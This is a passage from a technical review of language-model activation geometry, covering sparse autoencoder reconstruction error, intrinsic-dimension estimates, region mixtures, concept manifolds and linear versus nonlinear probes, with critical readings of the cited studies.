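Even content error is a poor predictor of how much an SAE's reconstructions will disturb the model. Among Delisle and Tan's nine models, the SAEs for Pythia-70M have the lowest content error, 11 percent, yet replacing that model's activations with reconstructions raises its loss by 0.176. In Llama-3.1-8B, the content error is 26 percent, but the loss rises by only 0.089. Later layers may correct more of the error in Llama, which has 15 layers after the replacement while Pythia-70M has two, though the models also differ in many other ways.

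Claflin found that a standard SAE's errors changed the predictions of OpenLLaMA-3B about three times as much as random errors of the same length, similar to earlier results on other models. The choice of random errors may explain much of this gap. Engels and colleagues cite studies in which the gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. Real activations barely vary in most directions, and the model may be less sensitive to changes in those directions.

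An informal research log by a single author, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), examines how this mismatch changes with model size. The author trained SAEs on the middle layers of three Pythia models, each on 10 million tokens. With eight active features per token, the results were:

| Model | R² | Average relative error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.81 | 0.51 | 63% |
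| Pythia-160M | 0.91 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.57 | 73% |

R² rises with model size, although the reconstructions of the largest model do the most damage. The largest model also has the highest relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, averaged over tokens. R² still rises because the variance grows faster than the squared error. In a matching pair of runs, the squared error per token is nearly four times as large in the 410M model as in the 70M model, while the variance is 18 times as large.

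Most of the extra variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Based on the log's measure of how evenly the variance is spread, PC1 accounts for 85 to 92 percent of the variance in the 410M model, compared with 25 to 50 percent in the 70M model. If both SAEs reconstruct PC1 well, the content error is 0.26 to 0.50 in the larger model and 0.26 to 0.39 in the smaller one. The larger model's SAE may therefore reconstruct content no better than the smaller model's, despite its much higher R².

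The evidence that behaviour gets worse with scale is weaker. In the main comparison, the 410M model had a higher R² and a larger relative rise in loss than the 70M model at all six limits on active features, from 8 to 256. But each setting had only one trained SAE, and the confidence intervals for the three models in the table overlap. The larger SAEs also had more features that never became active, which suggests they needed more training.

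Further runs support this explanation. With 32 active features, training on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the rise in loss from 27 to 10 percent in the 70M model and from 29 to 8 percent in the 410M model, so the larger model now did better. With eight active features, training on 50 million tokens halved the rise in the 70M model, from 66 to 33 percent, but the log has no matching run for the 410M model. R² can therefore make an SAE for a larger model look better than it is, but these experiments don't establish that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

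### Changes with depth

The same log compares early and middle layers by how many active features an SAE needs to keep the rise in loss below a given level. The estimates come from interpolating between the six limits:

| Model | Largest rise in loss | Features needed, early layer | Features needed, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 15% | 41 | 71 |
| Pythia-70M | 10% | 62 | 117 |
| Pythia-410M | 15% | 55 | 98 |
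| Pythia-410M | 10% | 107 | 188 |

Middle layers need about 1.75 to 1.9 times as many active features as early ones. This could mean that their activations combine more features, or that later computation is more sensitive to errors in them. The short training may also explain part of the difference. The log doesn't allow a fair comparison of the models' late layers, because the late layer is the last one in the 70M model but not in the 410M model.

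R² is also a better guide to behaviour at some depths than at others. For a fixed number of active features, the model with the higher R² tended to preserve behaviour slightly better at the early layers but preserved it worse at the middle layers. Massive activations probably cause part of this difference, since the middle layers are where one direction dominates the variance in both models.

Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 before training in Pythia-1.4B raised sharing among the 50 most important features from 14 to 68 percent at layer 3 and from 8 to 92 percent at layer 12. At the last layer, where PC1 no longer dominates, sharing was already 96 percent, and removing PC1 did not improve it.

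To test whether an SAE's error looks like a sum of missing features, Engels and colleagues measured how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error's squared length. If a feature missing from the SAE always has strength 0 or 3, for example, it adds 0 or 9 to the squared length, which a linear function can predict by multiplying the strength by 3. For SAEs with about 50 active features, the R² of this prediction is low in the first few layers, rises quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, and drops steeply in the last few.

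In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, the identity of the token predicts the error's length better than a linear function of the activation does. The activations there still depend mostly on the current token, so an SAE may simply reconstruct some tokens well and others badly. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that SAE features stay active over more successive tokens as depth increases. SAEs with the same dictionary size and number of active features therefore have to reconstruct different information at different depths, and a change in their error across layers doesn't by itself show that the activations become more or less curved.

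## Shape measured without a reconstruction score

Reconstruction error depends on the shape of the activations, but also on their lengths, the code and the training. Other methods examine the shape more directly by counting the directions in which activations vary, dividing the activations into regions, or testing what a linear classifier can extract from them.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

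The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of independent directions in which its points vary locally. A bent wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each point on it has three coordinates in space.

The two-neighbour method estimates this number from distances alone. For each activation, it takes the distance r₁ to the nearest other activation and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If activations fill k dimensions evenly, the number of them within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵏ, and the probability that μ exceeds a number m is m⁻ᵏ. On a line, half of the ratios exceed 2. In 20 dimensions, half exceed only 1.035, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The logarithm of μ has an average of 1/k, so the estimate from n activations is

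k̂ = n / (log μ₁ + … + log μₙ).

Suppose five activations have the ratios 1.02, 1.03, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.10. Their logarithms add up to 0.242, and 5/0.242 is about 21.

Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the ratios unchanged, and each activation contributes only one ratio. So if massive activations make up 1 or 2 percent of the tokens, they have little influence on this estimate, although they can almost entirely determine the result of a PCA.

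*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* applies the method to every layer of six models, using about 1,800 activations per layer from all token positions in Wikipedia passages. It also uses a second estimator, which draws on more than two neighbours:

| Model | Numbers per activation | Peak, two neighbours | Peak, more neighbours | Last layer, more neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
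| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In all six models, the estimate rises to a peak in the middle layers and falls towards the final layers. The paper calls this an hourglass, although the profile is widest in the middle. The peak barely depends on model width.

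The rise and fall may not hold for all models. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, also found low intrinsic dimensions in 11 models, but the pattern across layers differed between architectures. They recorded activations only at the last token of each text, which may contribute to the difference.

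The estimate of 20 is uncertain because 1,800 points are very few in so many dimensions. If they filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, a point near the centre would typically be about 0.7 radii from its nearest neighbour, so the estimate would hardly be local. Shrinking that distance to a tenth of the radius would take about 10²⁰ points. With so few points, the method also tends to underestimate high dimensions; for a flat cloud that varies equally in 200 directions, it would give well below 100. The estimates are more useful for comparing layers with the same number of points than as exact counts.

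### Effective linear dimension

PCA gives a different count: the number of principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed this number at each layer for shares from 50 to 95 percent. Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models need hundreds of components to explain most of the variance, but in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, one or two components can explain as much as 90 percent.

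The second group also has very large values in those layers. They reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B are around 30 to 40 and occur in the last layers. GPT-2's activations have an intrinsic dimension of 19, meaning that they vary locally in 19 directions. They could not do this if they lay on a line or in a plane, so the one or two components reflect outliers and not a simple shape.

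Li and Subramani's Llama result probably differs from Delisle and Tan's because it excludes the marker that opens each text. Delisle and Tan found a dominant PC1 in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but that dominance depends on the first position of each text. Llama's massive activation probably sits on the opening marker, and Li and Subramani recorded only the nouns, verbs and adjectives in their sentences. In Qwen, PC1 dominates even without the first position, and both studies found the collapse to one or two components.

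The participation ratio counts directions without needing a cutoff. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is 100 for 100 directions of equal variance. If one direction holds 93 percent of the variance, the ratio is at most 1.16, however many other directions there are.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, computed this ratio at the last token of each prompt, using the leading components that remained after removing the direction of the token the model was about to predict. In ten instruction-tuned models, the participation ratio averaged about 4 for questions with one-token answers and about 14 for open-ended story openings, so it depends strongly on which texts the researcher chooses. It did not grow with the width of the model. It also cannot exceed 223, because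 224 prompts can vary in at most 223 directions.

### Few local directions, many components

In GPT-2, the number of linear components can be compared with the intrinsic dimension once PC1 is excluded. In Delisle and Tan's results, the first 64 components after PC1 explain only 46 percent of the remaining variance at the middle layer, while the intrinsic dimension peaks at about 19. If the activations lay in a flat 19-dimensional subspace, 19 components would explain all the variance.

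Curvature could account for the difference. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet it can take 90 components to explain 90 percent of its variance. So could many flat pieces at different angles, such as 100 perpendicular lines, which have the same effect. The sparse features that SAEs assume would produce such pieces, so a low intrinsic dimension is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

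Part of the difference may also come from the small sample. A useful control would be 1,800 random vectors with the same covariance matrix as the activations, which would have the same principal components but no curves or clusters. If the two-neighbour method also estimated their dimension at 20, the low estimate would not be evidence of curves or clusters in the activations.

### A mixture of flat regions

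Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations as a collection of flat regions. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers, in which an activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region and Wₖ is a matrix whose ten columns are the main directions of variation around it. The ten coordinates in z give the activation's position along these directions, and ε is noise, independent in each coordinate of the activation. Both z and ε follow normal distributions. Each region also has a parameter for the share of activations that belong to it.

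To fit the mixture, Shafran and colleagues run k-means, which groups activations by their nearest centre. They then adjust all parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

To reconstruct an activation, the method computes the probability that it came from each region and uses these probabilities as weights. One region usually gets nearly all the weight, so the code is in effect a region number and ten coordinates. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate on Wikipedia text:

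| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 | Mixture, 8,000 | Mixture, 32,000 | k-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

In Shafran and colleagues' own figures, all three mixtures have lower error than the SAEs at Llama's layer 8, and the largest mixture has slightly lower error at Gemma's layer 18. This contradicts their statement that SAEs have the lower error in all settings.

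The Llama result is suspicious because even k-means, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, has less than a quarter of the SAE's error. Massive activations could explain this. The marker that opens a text has the same activation every time, so a single centre can reproduce it exactly, while even a small relative error by the SAE on such a large activation would add a lot to the average error. Measuring the error without the first position would test this explanation.

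At Gemma's layer 18, the mixture with 8,000 regions has about 88,000 stored vectors, counting centres and directions, and the SAE has about 65,000. Their errors differ by less than 2 percent, although the mixture uses only ten coordinates per token. At layer 6, the SAE has a clearly lower error than even the mixture with 32,000 regions.

K-means, which uses no directions inside each region, has 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's error with the same number of regions. It needs 32,000 regions to come close to a mixture with 1,000. Activations therefore vary within each region rather than forming tight clusters, and a few local directions capture a good part of this variation.

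Neighbouring regions often share a theme. Of 670 regions that a language model judged, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent with all three. We would expect this if flat patches covered a larger curved set, but separate clusters with related meanings could also lie close together.

### What the regions add to global directions

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether regions help locate information that the model uses. In one group of tasks, a method has to find the part of an activation that holds an entity's country, continent or language, and change the model's answer by replacing that part. In another task, it has to do the same for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

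For Gemma, the region centres alone did about as well as the full mixture on country, continent and language. On the multiple-choice task, their accuracy was 39 percent, compared with 80 percent for the full mixture, so variation inside the regions is evidently necessary there.

A single factor analyser, which has one set of directions for all activations, matched the mixture on the first group but reached only 35 percent on multiple choice. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But PCA also uses one set of directions for all activations and reaches 78 percent, which counts against this explanation. On Llama, PCA beats the mixture, 74 percent to 71. The single factor analyser had at most 50 directions, as many as one region of the mixture, and this may explain its failure better than the lack of regions does.

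In a steering test, they moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre. On Gemma, the median score was roughly twice that of steering with SAE features. The score combined fluency with how clearly the intended concept appeared in the text. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either steering method. The test shows that a region's centre carries content the model can use. It is weak evidence about shape, because mixing in the average activation from texts about films would probably make the model write about films whether the activations form curves, clusters or a flat cloud.

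### Circles and concept manifolds

In an early example of a curved concept, Engels and colleagues reported that language models place the days of the week around a circle, and likewise the months of the year. They also intervened on the circles, and the results indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calendar arithmetic. Such an intervention establishes more than a plot does, because a circle could appear in the activations without affecting the output.

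A circle also makes some computations simple. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so adding two days means rotating by about 103 degrees. This rotation is a linear operation even though the points lie on a curve.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for curved concepts without choosing them in advance. They recorded activations at 100,000 token positions in each layer of nine models and scaled every activation to the same length. They then reduced each activation to 50 numbers with UMAP, a nonlinear method that keeps neighbouring points close. The clustering method HDBSCAN grouped the points in dense areas and left the rest unassigned. Specht and colleagues treat each cluster as a concept manifold, a set that may be curved.

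The alignment score between two layers measures how many pairs of tokens are grouped the same way, either together or apart, at both layers. Suppose one layer groups four tokens as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The layers agree on three of the six pairs, so the score is 0.5. The actual score also allows partial membership. Each token has a list of memberships between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two tokens is 1 minus half the summed absolute differences between their lists.

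Under this formula, two tokens that belong to no cluster count as completely similar because their lists contain only zeros. At a typical layer, about 55 percent of tokens belong to no cluster, and the share grows from about 35 percent in early layers to 60 percent in late ones. Two layers can therefore score well partly because the same tokens are unassigned at both.

In several of the larger models, the scores form two blocks, one in the middle layers and one near the end. Layers within a block align well with one another, while elsewhere a layer aligns mainly with its close neighbours. Clusters that a language model labelled as purely syntactic dominate through the first half or two thirds of the network, and mixed syntactic and semantic clusters become more common later.

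Specht and colleagues compared their score with three baselines. One uses 512 principal components, and two use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between activations at one layer with those at another. For each layer, they checked whether the best match was an adjacent layer, and how many standard deviations the best neighbour's score lay above the layer's average:

| Method | Best match is adjacent | Standard deviations above average |
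|---|---|---|
| PCA | 98.3% | 1.87 |
| CKA, linear | 97.8% | 1.29 |
| CKA, nonlinear | 100% | 1.71 |
| Specht and colleagues | 99.7% | 2.52 |

The clusters distinguish neighbouring layers from distant ones more sharply than the baselines do, but the test does not show that curvature causes the difference. PCA, a linear method, scores higher than nonlinear CKA and also reveals structure between layers that linear CKA misses. Dense clusters can be flat or nearly pointlike, and the method does not measure their curvature. Specht and colleagues use the clusters only to compare layers and models; they do not test whether the models compute with them. The natural next steps would be to measure curvature within the clusters and to intervene along them.

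### Linear and nonlinear probes

Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units to predict two properties of a word from the activations at each layer of 25 models. One was the word's inflection, such as past tense or plural. The other was its lexeme, the base word, which is "walk" for both "walks" and "walked".

Linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 90 percent or more at nearly every depth in English, and the MLPs did about equally well. Lexemes were harder to read in later layers, and the advantage of the MLP varied greatly between models. The table gives its accuracy on English lexemes minus that of the linear probe, in percentage points:

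| Model | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | +4.8 | +11.5 | +14.3 | +15.5 | +12.2 |
| GPT-2 | −1.0 | +10.6 | +14.6 | +8.7 | −45.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.1 | +1.4 | +6.1 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.4 | −3.7 | −4.2 | −14.6 | −11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.3 | +16.0 | +29.1 | +23.2 | +13.2 |

Li and Subramani write that lexeme information becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. BERT and Qwen partly fit this description, but in several models the MLP's advantage over the linear probe peaks in the middle layers and disappears by the last. Where the MLP scores far below the linear probe, its training probably failed. At GPT-2's last layer, for example, the MLP identifies only 7.5 percent of lexemes, while the linear probe identifies 53 percent.

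An MLP can also score well by memorizing which words go with which labels. As a control, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The linear probes are usually at least as selective as the MLPs, so much of the MLPs' extra accuracy may come from memorization.

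However, selectivity can be low for lexemes even when the activation encodes them. A probe that recognizes the form "walked" can learn to map it to either the lexeme "walk" or a random label, so it can also succeed on the control task. This may be why lexeme selectivity is low for both kinds of probe.

Turkish is the main exception among the six languages. For several model families, the MLP is more selective than the linear probe, especially for lexemes, so it finds information that the linear probe misses. Turkish also has the steepest drop in linear lexeme accuracy, from about 95 percent in early layers to 25 percent in late ones. Turkish words take many forms, and Li and Subramani suggest that having so many rare ones makes the task harder. In a small Russian model, the MLP is also slightly more selective for lexemes in the later layers, by about 0.03.

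Saglam and colleagues tested broader categories by passing abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 models and fitting a linear boundary between each pair of fields. Most pairs were separable, and the separation was clearer in deeper layers and wider models. Computer science and electrical engineering were the usual exception.

Greater width makes separation easier even when the labels are meaningless, because the points have more dimensions. If a set has no more points than dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate the points however they are labelled, which is why Saglam and colleagues excluded the two smallest fields. Even with twice as many points as dimensions, such a boundary exists for about half of all random labellings. Fitting boundaries to shuffled labels would show how much of the separability comes from the number of dimensions alone. Width cannot explain why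 separability rises with depth, because every layer of a model has the same width.

### A readable label and a compressible activation

A linear probe needs only one useful direction per label, while linear compression has to keep most of the variance. Suppose activations vary equally and independently along 4,096 directions, and the label is whether the first coordinate is positive. A linear probe is always right, but PCA with 64 components explains only 1.6 percent of the variance. Conversely, PCA needs only two components to reconstruct activations that fill a flat plane, but no linear probe can separate the points whose two coordinates have the same sign from the rest.

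A linear probe can decode a label even when the activations lie on a curve. On the weekday circle, the probe's score for Tuesday can be a weighted sum of the coordinates that is largest at Tuesday's angle. If the other days are scored the same way, each day gets the highest score at its own position, and the probe classifies all seven perfectly. High probe accuracy at every layer is therefore not evidence against the circle, or against curvature in general.

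The model's output depends on such a direction. Guda found that the angle between the predicted token's direction and the directions in which activations vary most averages 84 to 87 degrees. He concludes that models keep the prediction separate from most other variation. But two random directions in thousands of dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so the predicted token's direction is slightly closer to the high-variance directions than a random direction would be.

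### Do activations lie in a thin shell?

In high dimensions, vectors with many independent random coordinates all have nearly the same length, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. If 4,096 coordinates each follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the length is about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Guda argues that activations behave this way and must therefore carry information in their direction instead of their length. He reports that the lengths fit this pattern in all 18 models he tested.

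The claim seems incompatible with massive activations, which can make a vector dozens of times as long as others at the same layer. Guda argues that normalization at every layer constrains the length of the residual stream, but in most current models it fixes only the length of the copy passed to each block, so his argument does not remove the conflict.

The calculation also assumes many equally strong directions. For a normally distributed cloud centred at the origin, the relative spread in length is about 1/√(2p), where p is the participation ratio. With p = 4,096, the spread is 1.1 percent. Guda reports participation ratios between 33 and 65 for the largest part of the stream, after removing the prediction and the leading components. Those ratios would give a spread of 9 to 12 percent. A large average activation would make the shell look thinner, because it adds the same vector to every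 token.

The choice of tokens probably explains most of the disagreement. Guda records activations at the last token of each prompt, which is almost never the first token of the text, so his sample should contain few of Llama-3.1-8B's massive activations. The choice of models is a less likely explanation, because Guda's 18 models include some from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, in which Delisle and Tan found a dominant PC1.

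The Qwen results are harder to reconcile because Qwen's massive activations also occur after the first position, even on the ordinary words that Li and Subramani recorded. Guda tested larger Qwen models and far fewer tokens, so his prompts may have ended on tokens without massive activations. Measuring the lengths at every position in his Qwen models would show whether the shell holds for most tokens or only for the ones he chose.
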